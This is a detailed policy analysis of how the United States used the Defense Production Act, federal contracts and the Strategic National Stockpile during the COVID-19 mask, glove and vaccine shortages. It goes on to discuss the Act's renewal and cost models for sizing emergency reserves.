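American production of N95s rose from about 46 million a month in March 2020 to 281 million a month by May 2021, which was more than the country was then estimated to need. Four federally funded projects added just over 50 million of the extra 235 million, or about a fifth. Manufacturers' own investments presumably account for most of the rest, though some companies may have invested because they had large federal orders to fill.

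Only six of the 60 production projects used Title III of the Act, and those six were worth about $200 million. The other 54, worth about $2.9 billion, used ordinary contracting powers and emergency money from Congress. Half of all the projects were for testing materials. By September 2021, 19 of the 60 had reached their agreed rate of production, and the last were due to do so in 2024.

The CARES Act, the main relief law of March 2020, gave the Defense Department $1 billion for purchases under the Defense Production Act. About $200 million went to medical supplies and $100 million to a loan programme. The department spent the rest on defence suppliers in financial distress, which may have been a sensible way to keep them in business but did not produce masks.

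Five of six companies that received federal money to expand told GAO that it let them grow faster than they could have alone, and three said they would not have made the investment without it. GAO warns that its sample cannot be generalized to the whole industry, and companies that have just received federal money have little reason to call it unnecessary. Still, the three companies' answers are some evidence that the payments added capacity the market would not have supplied.

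### The 3M case

The best-known use of the Act in the mask shortage involved 3M, one of the world's largest makers of N95 respirators. On 2 April 2020 President Trump signed a memorandum directing the homeland security secretary, acting through FEMA, to use all available authority under the Act to acquire as many N95s from 3M as FEMA's administrator thought appropriate.

3M replied the next day that it was already working with the administration to put FEMA's orders first. The disagreement was over the administration's request that 3M stop sending American-made respirators to Canada and Latin America. The company objected that health workers there depended on 3M, and that other countries might retaliate by keeping their own respirators at home, which could leave the United States with fewer than before.

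On 6 April the two sides announced a settlement under which 3M would import 166.5 million respirators over three months, mainly from its factory in China, and keep supplying Canada and Latin America. Officials later told GAO that all or nearly all of 166.5 million respirators on rated contracts had arrived by September 2020. The figures match exactly, so this was very probably the 3M order.

The quantities help explain why the administration settled. The agreement called for about 55 million respirators a month, and 3M was making about 35 million a month in the United States. Even if 3M had exported nothing and sold only to FEMA, its American output would have fallen well short. The additional respirators had to come from a factory in China, where a priority rating has no legal force and exports needed the government's consent. 3M had only just obtained permission to bring out 10 million.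 The Act let the president pressure 3M, but 3M secured the extra supply by persuading the Chinese government to allow exports.

The administration also restricted exports more broadly. In April the president issued an allocation order to stop companies from hoarding scarce medical goods, especially protective equipment, or sending them abroad. That month HHS used the order to make two American companies sell the department a shipment of masks they had imported. HHS and FEMA carried out the order until June 2021. According to GAO's June 2025 review of the Act, it was the only allocation order in fiscal years 2018 to 2024. FEMA officials said the country had previously used such orders only for raw materials, not finished products.

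### A military law in a health department

Agencies placed more than 2.5 million priority ratings over those seven years. HHS placed 82 of them, or about one in 30,000. The Defense Department placed 84 percent, by its own rough estimate, because it puts a rating on every procurement contract. Almost all the others came from the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency. Most medical suppliers had therefore never seen a rating before 2020, although companies that make aircraft parts handle them daily.

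HHS was also poorly prepared to use the Act. Its officials told GAO that their contracting staff had little experience or training with it and that they had to rely on the Defense Department to run production projects. The two departments then had trouble transferring money for the projects. FEMA, which coordinates use of the Act across the government, had four full-time employees in the office responsible for it. It borrowed 26 more during the pandemic, many of whom had to learn how the law worked before they could help.

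This inexperience became a practical problem when rated orders competed for the same supplies. HHS officials described more than ten companies with rated orders all trying to buy meltblown fabric at the same time. A rating does little to decide who is supplied first when nearly every buyer has one. In the spring of 2020, HHS, FEMA, the Defense Department and others began meeting to discuss how a rating would likely affect suppliers before they placed it.

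Defence industry representatives also told GAO that their members had seen vendors fail to pass ratings on to suppliers, partly because the vendors did not know they were supposed to. If a respirator maker does not rate its fabric order, the mill treats it like any other order. HHS trained its contracting officials in February 2022 and now offers individual training to companies that receive a rated order.

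Every rated order also delays other customers' orders. One maker of COVID-19 vaccines told GAO that ratings could leave fewer supplies for other lifesaving products, such as the seasonal flu vaccine. Many medicines use the same vials, filters and filling lines, and a hospital waiting for an unrated drug might never learn why it was late. HHS can reduce these delays by rating private contracts too, and by March 2023 it had rated some so that medical manufacturers could obtain raw materials.

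No one knows how often ratings displaced other buyers, because agencies can see where they place a rating but not whether the company had to rearrange its orders to comply. For the first year of the pandemic, the public could not even easily see which contracts had ratings. GAO recommended better reporting in November 2020, and the White House budget office began collecting the data on a single website in July 2021. The website shows how often agencies used the power but cannot show how many days each rating saved, which one would need to know to judge the results.

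The voluntary agreement came too late to help much. FEMA began work on it in April 2020, established it on 17 August and held the first meeting to carry it out in October. The Act's mandatory waiting periods caused part of the delay. In 2021 FEMA officials stressed that the agreement had given them industry contacts they lacked at the start. By 2025 officials and industry representatives were telling GAO that it had arrived too late to make a meaningful difference and had duplicated other work. An agreement signed in 2019 would have cost very little and might have been useful in March 2020.

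### Would earlier use have helped?

Some members of Congress pressed the administration to use the Act sooner. President Trump invoked it on 18 March but said that day that he would use it only in a worst case. His first order to a named company, which directed General Motors to make ventilators, came nine days later. By then the Stockpile had sent out nearly all its masks.

The administration and business groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, preferred voluntary supply. They argued that manufacturers were already running their factories around the clock and knew their supply chains better than any official. The president's comparison of compulsory orders to nationalisation is weak, because a rated order is a paid purchase and the Pentagon had been placing hundreds of thousands of them a year without owning the factories. The practical argument is better, because manufacturers expanded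 mostly with their own investment, and a department with few trained staff could easily have rated the wrong orders in a supply chain it did not understand. The scramble for meltblown fabric suggests that this worry was justified.

But when supply is voluntary, companies choose which customers to serve first, and they may reasonably favor the one who pays most or has bought from them longest. Existing contracts could also keep a company from putting hospitals first when it wanted to. A priority rating gives it legal cover for breaking those contracts, so some manufacturers may have had reason to welcome compulsion.

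The date HHS first ordered N95s in bulk probably mattered more than the date the president invoked the Act, though much of the argument at the time was about the latter. A 2012 executive order had already delegated the power to rate orders to several departments, including HHS, which had its own system for health resources. But HHS declared a public health emergency on 31 January and didn't place its first bulk order for N95s until 12 March, so before then it had no bulk order to rate.

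An earlier rated order could have given the Stockpile many more masks. At the March rate, American factories would have produced about 60 million N95s in those six weeks, five times what the Stockpile later shipped. Before the pandemic, most of their output went to industries such as construction and mining. If HHS had secured half of the 60 million, the Stockpile would have had about 30 million more to send out in March. Hospitals would have gained fewer than that, because some of those respirators were going to them anyway and the FDA did not authorise most industrial models for health care until 2 March. HHS would also have needed the money, and Congress did not pass its first emergency funding for the pandemic until early March.

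For other goods the gain is more doubtful. A priority rating could not have fixed the CDC's test kit, and ventilator makers needed months to increase output even with priority. New factories take even longer, and fewer than a third of the production projects were complete by September 2021. If they had started six weeks earlier, the extra masks would have arrived about six weeks sooner, still long after the first wave.

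GAO had suggested a better remedy in 2008, when it advised HHS and other departments to consider approving programmes and placing ratings on contracts for likely emergency supplies before an emergency began. The agencies later replied that procedures for this were in place or under review. If HHS had signed and rated such a contract for respirators in 2018, for example, an official could have activated it in January 2020 without first learning the law.

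HHS began making its own Title III investments after the pandemic. The first two, in August and September 2024, totaled $26 million and were meant to increase American production of pharmaceutical ingredients. Officials told GAO that the process was slow and difficult because no civilian agency had asked for the necessary presidential determination before. Across all agencies, Title III investments in fiscal years 2018 to 2024 totaled about $3.2 billion, including roughly $234 million for health production. The Defense Department also made a $410 million loan in 2023 to a manufacturer of vaccines and critical medicines.

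### The Act's renewal

Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, and lately Congress has renewed them for months at a time. The last long extension, in 2018, ran to 30 September 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records that the defence law of December 2025 moved the expiry date from 30 January to 30 September 2026.

As of 5 December 2026, the Act's latest extension runs only to 11 December. The extension appears in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), an August draft of the stopgap spending law that the president signed on 2 September. *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) reports that he invoked the Act in October, after the old expiry date, which is consistent with the extension.

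Congress is considering a longer renewal. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill that would extend the Act to 30 September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved that bill in April by 41 votes to none. The House has also passed a defence bill that would renew the Act through 2031, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*. On 3 December Senate leaders were preparing to combine the annual defence bill with another stopgap spending measure but had no final deal (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*).

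The committee's bill would make Title III easier to use. The fund that pays for it could carry $2 billion into the next year instead of $750 million, and purchases and subsidies above a set threshold would no longer need a separate act of Congress. The bill would also put more emphasis on public health in the definition of national defence.

The bill would, however, narrow the president's powers under Title I. The president can now use priority ratings whenever he considers them necessary or appropriate for national defence. Under the bill he could use them only in response to a national emergency or natural disaster that he has declared, or a public health emergency declared by the health secretary. This would have made little difference in 2020, because the health secretary declared an emergency six weeks before HHS ordered its masks. An AI emergency would need a presidential declaration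 first, unless it also threatened public health. The bill would do more to hinder preparation. Read literally, the new conditions would stop HHS from following GAO's 2008 advice to rate contracts before an emergency, such as those for masks or medicines, unless another declared emergency happened to cover them.

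## What became of the factories and stocks built in the emergency?

By May 2021 American factories were making more N95 respirators than the country needed. About 70 percent of the roughly 100 companies that had entered the mask business during the pandemic later closed, according to industry estimates in Midland Paper's *The U.S. Invested Millions to Produce Masks at Home. Now Nobody's Buying*. Production of N95 and surgical masks fell by more than 90 percent between 2021 and 2023. Several federally funded glove projects never produced a glove. The Stockpile became much larger, but its regular budget was too small to replace the new goods when they expired.

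### Masks

Demand for protective equipment fell in the spring of 2021 as Americans got vaccinated and Asian factories resumed exports. In March, a Connecticut plastics company closed a second site it had leased to make the equipment and cut 65 jobs, according to GBH's *Local manufacturers once a COVID-19 lifeline for Connecticut now struggle to sell* (2021). The company could still go back to making parts for knee replacements and submarines.

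Companies that made only masks had nothing to go back to. Lloyd Armbrust, who founded one of them, said in a report carried by Michigan Public (2021) that he could keep his plant open for four more months at most. He expected all 28 members of his trade group, the American Mask Manufacturers Association, to close within 90 days and send their machines to the dump. That was too gloomy, but not by much. The group had about 50 members at its largest, and roughly half of them had closed by the time the mask mandate for travel ended in 2022, according to Washington Examiner's *What will mask manufacturers do now that the mandate has ended?*

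A year into the pandemic, doctors and nurses were still reusing N95s, yet the Miami company DemeTech had 30 million it could not sell (American Bankruptcy Institute's *American Mask-Making Companies Struggling with Inflated Inventories and Selling Challenges*). Mask makers faced cheap imports, but the trade group also blamed CDC guidance, written during the shortage, that had health workers reuse disposable respirators. It wanted the CDC to withdraw the guidance (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Glut of Chinese masks undercuts US companies*).

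The government could not buy enough to keep all these companies going. The Stockpile passed its target of 300 million N95s in February 2021 and had twice that a year later. FreightWaves' *Dozens of US mask makers say they're about to shut down* adds that all the N95s HHS bought during the pandemic were American-made. (That presumably leaves out the respirators 3M imported for FEMA.)

### Gloves

Americans use more than 100 billion medical exam gloves a year, nearly all of them from Asia. HHS invested about $574 million in six companies to add capacity for 7.2 billion a year. The Baltimore Banner found that by 2024 only two of the six were making gloves, and one of those was Showa, the only established glove maker in the group. But JD Vance, then a senator, wrote in *Vance Letter to HHS on PPE Shortages* (2024) that none of the funded facilities was operating.

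Three of the stalled projects together received about $290 million in public money. The table draws mainly on WAER's *More medical gloves are coming from China* (2023).

| Company | Federal money | Plan | Result by 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Star NBR, Virginia | $123 million | Rubber for 12 billion gloves a year | Plant unfinished, with only test batches made |
| United Safety Technology, Maryland | $96 million | Up to 10 billion gloves a year | No gloves; HHS ended the contract for cause |
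| Renco, New Hampshire | $70 million | Four high-speed glove lines | Lines not fully assembled; over 100 workers laid off |

Scott Maier, Blue Star's chief executive, said officials told him that his contract required him to create the capacity to make rubber, but not to make any. The plant needed about $60 million more before it could start. To break even, it would have to sell at least 40,000 metric tons a year, and Maier doubted that the few American glove makers would buy that much. He had planned a glove factory next door that would have used some of the rubber and shared the start-up costs, but he never got the money for it. The federal lender says he withdrew his application, but Maier says the lender ran out of time. Hundreds of the plant's motors sat in a humidity-controlled shed, according to *$123M nitrile glove plant in stasis after temporary shortage* in Becker's Hospital Review.

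Chinese manufacturers were by then selling gloves for about two cents each. Dan Izhaky, who founded United Safety Technology, called that price artificially low and said private investors left once they saw that American manufacturers could not match it. Tinglong Dai, an operations researcher at Johns Hopkins, told The Baltimore Banner that China had subsidised its medical manufacturers for years. But the American projects also ran into inflation and unexpected costs. Izhaky came from Wall Street, and Showa's survival suggests that manufacturing experience helped, though it is only one company.

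### The vaccine plant in Baltimore

Unlike gloves, a vaccine against a disease that has not yet appeared has no buyers in ordinary years. So after the 2009 influenza vaccine came too late, HHS tried paying for standby capacity. In 2012 BARDA, its research and development authority, signed contracts with two companies and a university. Each site was meant to be able to produce 50 million doses of pandemic influenza vaccine within four months, and to help other developers make new drugs and vaccines between emergencies.

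BARDA spent about $400 million on buildings, equipment and training at the three sites. Of this, $137 million went to Emergent BioSolutions, whose Bayview plant in Baltimore was one of the three. GAO found that BARDA placed only six small orders with the sites before the pandemic, worth $33 million in all, or about $4 million a year. Officials estimated that keeping a single site ready would cost $30 million to $60 million a year. A government review in 2018 found that two of the sites were using none of their capacity and the third was using 7 percent.

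Other manufacturers were reluctant to rent the space, partly because the government could push them out in an emergency. BARDA also avoided formally declaring the sites ready, since it would then have owed them fees it could not afford.

In May 2020 HHS gave Emergent a $628 million contract, chiefly to reserve capacity for COVID-19 vaccines. That summer Johnson & Johnson hired the company for $482 million and AstraZeneca hired it for $174 million. Emergent's Bayview plant had about 100 workers and needed at least 400, according to Pharma Manufacturing. It also had to start making two unfamiliar vaccines in the same building.

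HHS had already been warned about Emergent's plant. *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), a report by Democratic-led House committees, including the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, describes two inspections in April 2020. BARDA inspectors found a "failure of quality systems". FDA inspectors found that employees lacked training for their jobs and that the plant did too little to keep materials from contaminating each other. In June, Emergent's head of manufacturing wrote to a colleague that "room to improve is a huge understatement".

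In March 2021, tests showed that AstraZeneca's vaccine had contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's large enough for up to 15 million doses. Emergent BioSolutions concluded that material for one vaccine had probably touched waste from the other in a shared weighing area. In April, FDA inspectors found peeling paint and brown or black residue on floors and walls, according to PharmTech's *Emergent BioSolutions Hit with FDA Form 483*. Production stopped and did not resume until August.

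The contaminated batch was a small part of the total loss. The figures below are in dose equivalents because Bayview made vaccine in bulk and some batches were stopped partway.

| What happened | Doses |
|---|---|
| Destroyed, late 2020 and early 2021 | 240 million |
| Expired in quarantine | 60 million |
| Rejected or abandoned after production resumed | 90 million |
| Declared unusable in August 2022 | 135 million |
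| Total lost | 525 million |
| Released by the FDA | About 180 million |

The last loss, reported in the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), meant that none of the 225 million doses made after the shutdown could be used. HHS had ended the contract by agreement in November 2021 to avoid a long legal fight. HHS told the committees that Emergent had received $330 million. GAO, using BARDA's figures, puts spending on the reserved capacity at $506 million.

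Emergent says the government never sent the work it had led the company to expect. "So we never kept the full staff that would be needed for commercial production," Dino Muzzin, a senior vice president, told Pharma Manufacturing. GAO's figures support him on this. The plant doubled in size in 2017, and keeping it ready from then until 2020 would have cost $90 million to $180 million, well below either figure for what HHS later paid.

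But a shortage of work does not explain why Emergent's employees removed warning tags from two containers of vaccine about an hour before FDA inspectors toured the plant in February 2021, or why the plant kept failing after the shutdown for repairs and retraining. HHS shares the blame because it awarded the contract weeks after its own inspectors had warned about the plant's quality controls. Muzzin responds that everyone knew the risks and Bayview was still the best option available.

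Emergent later agreed to pay shareholders $40 million over alleged wrongdoing by executives (Fierce Pharma's *Former Emergent CEO Kramer faces insider trading allegations in NY*). In January 2026 New York's attorney general sued its former chief executive, alleging insider trading, and the company paid a $900,000 penalty without admitting or denying the allegations (Gibson Dunn's *New York Attorney General Brings Unusual Insider Trading Action*). Emergent remains a federal supplier, with a new HHS contract worth about $54 million (Baker 2026, *Emergent BioSolutions Gets $60m in Smallpox Contracts*).

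HHS has replaced the 2012 programme with BioMaP, a consortium of manufacturers. GAO warned in 2023 that BioMaP had no lasting source of money, which had been the old programme's main weakness. By May 2026 BARDA had shown GAO a tool for tracking the new programme's risks, and GAO marked its recommendation as implemented. The tool is useful for tracking the funding risk, but it doesn't fund the production runs that keep a plant's staff in practice.

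### How far was the Stockpile refilled?

HHS committed $6.1 billion in pandemic relief money to supplies for the Stockpile in fiscal years 2020 and 2021, mostly ventilators and protective equipment. GAO compared the results with 90-day supply goals that officials set during the pandemic.

| Item | December 2019 | February 2022 | 90-day goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| N95 respirators | 12.6 million | 626 million | 300 million |
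| Surgical masks | 30.8 million | 412 million | 400 million |
| Gloves | 16.9 million | 4.3 billion | 4.5 billion |
| Gowns and coveralls | 4.8 million | 79 million | 265 million |
| Ventilators | 19,000 | 158,000 | 168,000 |
| Nasal swabs | None | 0.74 million (March) | 54 million |

Masks and ventilators were at or near their goals, but gowns were at less than a third of theirs and swabs had almost run out. Even the goal of 4.5 billion gloves would last the whole country about 16 days at ordinary rates of use, so planners must have expected the Stockpile to meet only part of the need.

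These counts date from early 2022. HHS began giving 400 million N95s to the public in January 2022, and Vance wrote that the gloves were due to expire in 2024. If American equipment lasts about five years, as most British equipment does, nearly everything bought in 2020 and 2021 will have expired by the end of 2026 unless HHS has replaced it or extended its shelf life. As of 2022, the Stockpile had no legal power to sell goods before they expired and use the money for new ones, though officials had asked Congress for that power.

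The regular budget did not grow to match. Congress provided $845 million for fiscal year 2022, but HHS estimated that it needed $1.8 billion to maintain what it had and add the new drugs and vaccines that BARDA had helped develop. Maintaining the ventilators alone would cost an estimated $111 million a year, or about $700 each. In July 2021 the Stockpile was still short of the recommended quantities of most of its older products, such as treatments for deliberate attacks.

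Coordination with the states has only partly improved. For a 2024 audit, GAO surveyed all 62 state, local and territorial health departments that receive federal preparedness money. They reported trouble finding out what the Stockpile held and which federal agency did what. HHS had set up a coordination office and was developing a system for tracking requests, but its main guidance dated from 2014 and named the wrong agency as the Stockpile's manager. Record-keeping, long a weakness, may have improved. In *ASPR Established Adequate Controls for Maintaining Physical Security and Inventory Records* (2025), the HHS Office of Inspector General reviewed one storage site favorably.

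### What might have kept the capacity alive?

Manufacturers mostly asked for longer contracts. The mask makers' association wanted the government to treat its members like defence companies and pay them to maintain and refill stockpiles, according to Advisory Board (2022). A bill in Congress would have spent $500 million a year for three years on domestic makers of medical equipment. Such contracts could have kept a few factories open, but not the whole industry. Replacing a stockpile of 300 million N95s every five years takes 5 million masks a month, less than 2 percent of the 281 million a month that American factories were making in May 2021.

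Buying more than the Stockpile needs is expensive. Eric Toner of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security likened the prices of foreign and American gloves to a penny and a nickel. HHS wanted factories to be able to make 7.2 billion gloves a year. At that price difference, buying that many American gloves would cost an extra $288 million a year, about a third of the Stockpile's 2022 budget, and would cover roughly 7 percent of national use. Toner thought it would be "a really hard sell".

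Buy-American rules create demand without a new subsidy. Greg LeRoy, who runs the watchdog group Good Jobs First, wanted the government to enforce them strictly when federal agencies buy gloves. But Vance reported that agencies could not comply with the existing rules, and most gloves go to private hospitals, which the rules do not cover. Greg Burel, the Stockpile's former director, told NPR that hospitals had no particular incentive to buy from the new factories. Manufacturers proposed reimbursing hospitals for the higher price, which would reach this larger market but require a new subsidy.

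Paying vendors to hold and rotate stock can keep it from expiring, but it does not prevent factory closures. HHS spent more than $1 billion on vendor contracts in 2020 and 2021, about 60 percent of it on packing and distributing vaccination kits. Only one contract, for $2 million, required a vendor to rotate a product. Officials told GAO that rotation made sense for an expensive drug with a short shelf life, but that holding protective equipment themselves was generally cheaper. Gloves may be an exception. The country uses as many in about 16 days as the whole reserve holds, so distributors could easily sell the stock before it expired.

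States and hospitals also built their own reserves. These are closer to patients, and a state can open its own warehouse without waiting for a federal decision. But the stocks expire, and by 2024 state officials were asking for federal help to manage the larger amounts they held. States had let earlier reserves lapse in the years after the 2009 pandemic.

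## How much should a reserve hold, and in what form?

Governments let their reserves lapse partly because a reserve costs money every year and may be needed only once in a generation. Operations research, the mathematics of running supply systems, has a simple rule for how much to hold, and it often justifies large stocks of masks and ventilators even when an emergency is unlikely. But the rule depends on the probability of an emergency, which nobody knows, and for many goods it is cheaper to hold a smaller stock and maintain a way to make more.

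### The stock-size rule

The newsvendor model takes its name from a seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many customers will come. The seller should keep adding papers as long as the chance of selling one more, times its price, exceeds what it costs. For a reserve, the equivalent rule is to hold another unit while

*p × L > c*

where *p* is the chance in any year that the unit will be needed, *L* is the loss it would then prevent, and *c* is the yearly cost of holding it.

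Suppose a mask costs $1, lasts five years and takes 5 cents a year to store, so holding it costs 25 cents a year. With a 3 percent chance of being needed each year, the mask is worth holding if using it would prevent a loss of more than $8.33 (25 cents divided by 0.03). Most masks do not prevent an infection. If one in a thousand did, an infection would have to cost at least $8,330 in illness, lost work and further spread to justify holding the masks.

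The chance *p* falls as the stock grows, because almost any epidemic would use the first million masks but only a very bad one would use the billionth. At a 1 percent chance, the same mask must prevent a loss of $25. *Building Resilience into the Nation's Medical Product Supply Chains* (2022), a report by a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, applies this to dividing money between products. If two products cost about the same and matter equally to patients, but the stock of one would cover 75 percent of possible shortages and the stock of the other 99 percent, moving money from the second to the first improves protection at no extra cost.

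The rule also shows why companies hold so little. A manufacturer that earns 10 cents on each mask loses only 10 cents for each one it can't supply, and a 3 percent chance of losing 10 cents does not justify spending 25 cents. The National Academies observe that makers of high-margin brand-name drugs usually keep reserves, while makers of cheap generics keep very little. In 2019 a quality problem at the main manufacturer of vincristine, a chemotherapy drug for children, caused a long and severe shortage.

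### Ventilators in Texas

*Stockpiling Ventilators for Influenza Pandemics* (Huang, Araz and colleagues, 2017) calculated how many ventilators Texas would need in three kinds of pandemic to leave an average of no more than five patients without one in the peak week.

| Pandemic | Expected peak demand | Ventilators needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mild, as in 2009 | 230 | 272 |
| Moderate, as in 1957 and 1968 | 903 | 1,172 |
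| Severe, as in 1918 | 10,333 | 15,697 |

Texas hospitals had 3,730 ventilators in 2009, which was ample for the first two pandemic scenarios but less than a quarter of the number needed for the third. The researchers did not estimate how likely each scenario was, so the state cannot determine from their results how many ventilators to buy.

The severe case also applies a stricter standard, since five patients going without a machine are about 2 percent of the 230 who need one in the mild case but only 0.05 percent of the 10,333 in the severe case. If Texas accepted the same proportion of unmet need in both cases, about 225 patients would go without in the severe case and the state would need roughly 12,200 machines. The last 3,450 or so machines would treat about 220 more patients, or one for every 16 machines.

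The last 3,450 ventilators may still be worth buying. A $15,000 ventilator that lasted ten years would cost about $2,200 a year, including the $700 a year that HHS expected to spend on maintenance. If a pandemic like that of 1918 had a 1 percent chance of happening each year, these machines would cost about $3.5 million for each additional patient treated. Preventing a death is usually valued at around $10 million, so they would be worth buying if they saved more than about a third of those patients. If the annual chance were 0.3 percent, they would not be worth buying even if every one of those patients survived. These estimates also depend on having enough trained staff, as Huang and colleagues assumed.

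### Stock as a bridge

A reserve does not have to last the whole emergency if factories can increase their output. Sodhi and Tang, in *Rethinking Industry's Role in a National Emergency*, argue that pandemics are too large and too rare for any national reserve to meet the need from inventory alone. The National Academies suggest holding enough to cover the time it takes to raise production. This bridging stock equals the total shortfall until production catches up with demand.

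In an invented example, a country needs 300 million masks a month in an emergency. Its factories start at 60 million a month and add another 60 million each month. If the government has paid for standby production lines, supply starts at 180 million a month and grows at the same rate.

| Month | Supply without standby lines | Gap | Supply with standby lines | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 million | 240 million | 180 million | 120 million |
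| 2 | 120 million | 180 million | 240 million | 60 million |
| 3 | 180 million | 120 million | 300 million | 0 |
| 4 | 240 million | 60 million | 300 million | 0 |
| 5 | 300 million | 0 | 300 million | 0 |
| Bridging stock | | 600 million | | 180 million |

The standby lines halve the gap in the first month but cut the stock needed by 70 percent, because they also shorten the time until supply catches up. At 25 cents a mask, the smaller stock saves $105 million a year, so the lines are worth having if they cost less than that per year.

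If officials take an extra month to order masks and output stays at 60 million in the meantime, the country without standby lines needs another 240 million masks. In 2020, HHS placed its first bulk order for N95s about six weeks after declaring an emergency.

*Pandemic risk management* (2020) applies similar reasoning to ventilators shared by three American states, with a limit on how many machines suppliers can make each day. In its model, relying on emergency production alone leaves an extreme shortage at the first peak. The model also assumes that the harm from a shortage rises with the square of its size, so being 100 ventilators short is 100 times as bad as being 10 short, rather than ten times as bad as under the simple rule. This favours a larger stock, and it may be more realistic if hospitals can improvise around a small shortage but not a large one.

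Governments often set targets in days of supply instead. *Personal protective equipment stockpile practices* (Walker, Toner and colleagues, 2025), a review of stockpiles around the world, found targets of 30 days at epidemic rates for Taiwan's medical institutions and three to six months for New Zealand. As with Finland's targets, the assumed rate of use matters. If the invented country normally uses 60 million masks a month, a three-month stock at its normal rate is 180 million. That is exactly enough with the standby lines, but would run out in about three weeks without them.

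A reserve can hold ingredients and materials as well as finished goods. If a drug company can quickly expand the plant that fills vials but not the one that makes the active ingredient, the National Academies suggest keeping a few weeks of finished vials and a much larger store of the ingredient. A second filling plant would add little protection if both plants bought their ingredient from the same supplier. Storing meltblown fabric might have worked similarly for respirators, whose makers were all competing for it in 2020.

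### Five ways to hold a reserve

| Form | Speed | Yearly cost | Decay | Risk of non-delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owned stock | Hours to days | Storage, upkeep and replacement | High for goods that expire | Low if inspectors check it |
| Vendor-held rotating stock | Days | A fee, lowest for goods that sell quickly | Low while ordinary sales continue | Moderate; vendors may run it down |
| Standby capacity | Weeks to months | Staff, upkeep and reservation fees | Skills and equipment fall out of date | Moderate; depends on staff and materials |
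| Standby contract | Weeks to months | Little, unless it pays for spare capacity | Terms and suppliers change | High when all customers call at once |
| Emergency purchase | Weeks to many months | None | None | Highest, with high prices and poor quality |

**Owned stock** takes up a lot of room. *Stockpiling Supplies for the Next Influenza Pandemic* describes a reserve that the US veterans' health system built for its medical centres. Most centres had no space for it, so the planners chose to lease a 10,000-square-foot warehouse, quoted at $100,000 to $140,000 a year.

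**Rotating stock** saves money when ordinary customers use the product before it expires. Taiwan rotates masks, respirators and gowns through a central store, local authorities and medical facilities, and Walker and colleagues report that the system pays only a quarter to a half of each item's cost. Australia rotated only one type of respirator, and the estimated saving was less than 1 percent over ten years. HIDA (2024), a distributors' trade group, wants its members to keep a buffer of medical products in their warehouses to meet the first surge in demand. Its members would presumably be paid to hold this stock, but the proposal is consistent with the bridging calculation.

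A supplier that owns the reserve stock can promise the same box to several customers, and none of them will notice until they all ask for it. The National Academies therefore recommend paying vendors for the stock and auditing them regularly, so that any shortfall is found before an emergency.

In 2023 the European Union reserved standby factory capacity for 325 million vaccine doses a year through a network called EU FAB. Four contractors must keep their plants up to date and their staff trained, and monitor their supplies, according to *Framework contract signed under EU4Health to guarantee a fast response* (2023), from HaDEA, the EU agency that runs the programme. The EU can activate the plants once it has recognised an emergency and decided to buy vaccines.

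The cost is less clear. The agency's call for bids, HaDEA (2022), gives a yearly budget of €160 million, while the European Commission's *EU FAB* (2022) describes the same sum as the overall budget. If the budget is yearly, the EU pays about 49 cents for each dose of annual capacity. With a 3 percent yearly chance of needing the plants, the arrangement is worthwhile if each dose prevents a loss of more than about €16 plus the price of the vaccine. That is a modest requirement in a pandemic, though someone must first develop a vaccine that these plants can make.

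**Standby contracts** vary in how much capacity they actually reserve. The veterans' health system had a pre-negotiated purchasing agreement that gave it a discount, but one supplier of protective equipment still warned of a six-to-nine-month delay. IndustryWeek's *There Are Better Ways to Build a Domestic PPE Supply Chain* proposes options, in which the government pays a manufacturer upfront to keep a set amount of capacity available. The payment can fund an extra production line. Without such a payment, the government has only a promise of supply, which Britain's suppliers could not keep in 2020.

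The National Academies also suggest "crisis prices". The government would publish a list of products and the events that would trigger an auction for them, so that companies could prepare to bid. This would cost the government almost nothing in advance and leave companies free to find the cheapest method. But a company would have to invest its own money for an auction that might never happen, so the promised price might need to be very high.

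Emergency buying was expensive in Britain. The government spent £12.5 billion on 32 billion items of protective equipment between February and July 2020, but only 2.6 billion items reached front-line organisations in that period, according to Healthcare Leader. Price rises accounted for about £10 billion of the spending, according to the National Audit Office's *The supply of personal protective equipment (PPE) during the COVID-19 pandemic*, so the same goods would have cost about £2.5 billion at earlier prices. By June 2021, 2.9 billion of the 12.6 billion items in stock had failed initial checks, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the management of PPE contracts* (2022).

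Even so, buying all 32 billion items in advance would not have paid for itself through lower prices alone. With a five-year shelf life, replacing them would cost about £500 million a year before storage. Avoiding a 3 percent yearly chance of overpaying by £10 billion would save an expected £300 million a year. Protecting staff and patients in the first months would have to justify the rest of the cost. The case for a smaller bridging stock is stronger, because the country would use it when prices were highest and deliveries least reliable.

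### Where the simple rule breaks down

Nobody knows the chance of a severe pandemic to within a few percentage points, and the answer depends heavily on that chance. At 10 percent a year, the mask in the first example needs to prevent a loss of only $2.50 to be worth stocking, while at 0.5 percent it needs to prevent $50. The National Academies warn that expected values are not very helpful for extremely rare disasters. A partial solution is to start from the harm and work out the break-even probability. If officials think a missing mask would do $50 of harm, they only have to judge whether the yearly chance of needing it is above 0.5 percent. That judgment is still a guess, but it is easier to debate than an exact probability.

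The rule also treats the goods as certain to arrive. If a supplier has a 50 percent chance of delivering in an emergency, the loss needed to justify paying for the arrangement doubles, from $8.33 to $16.67. The supplier's record in ordinary years is a poor guide to that chance, because in a pandemic every customer wants the same product.

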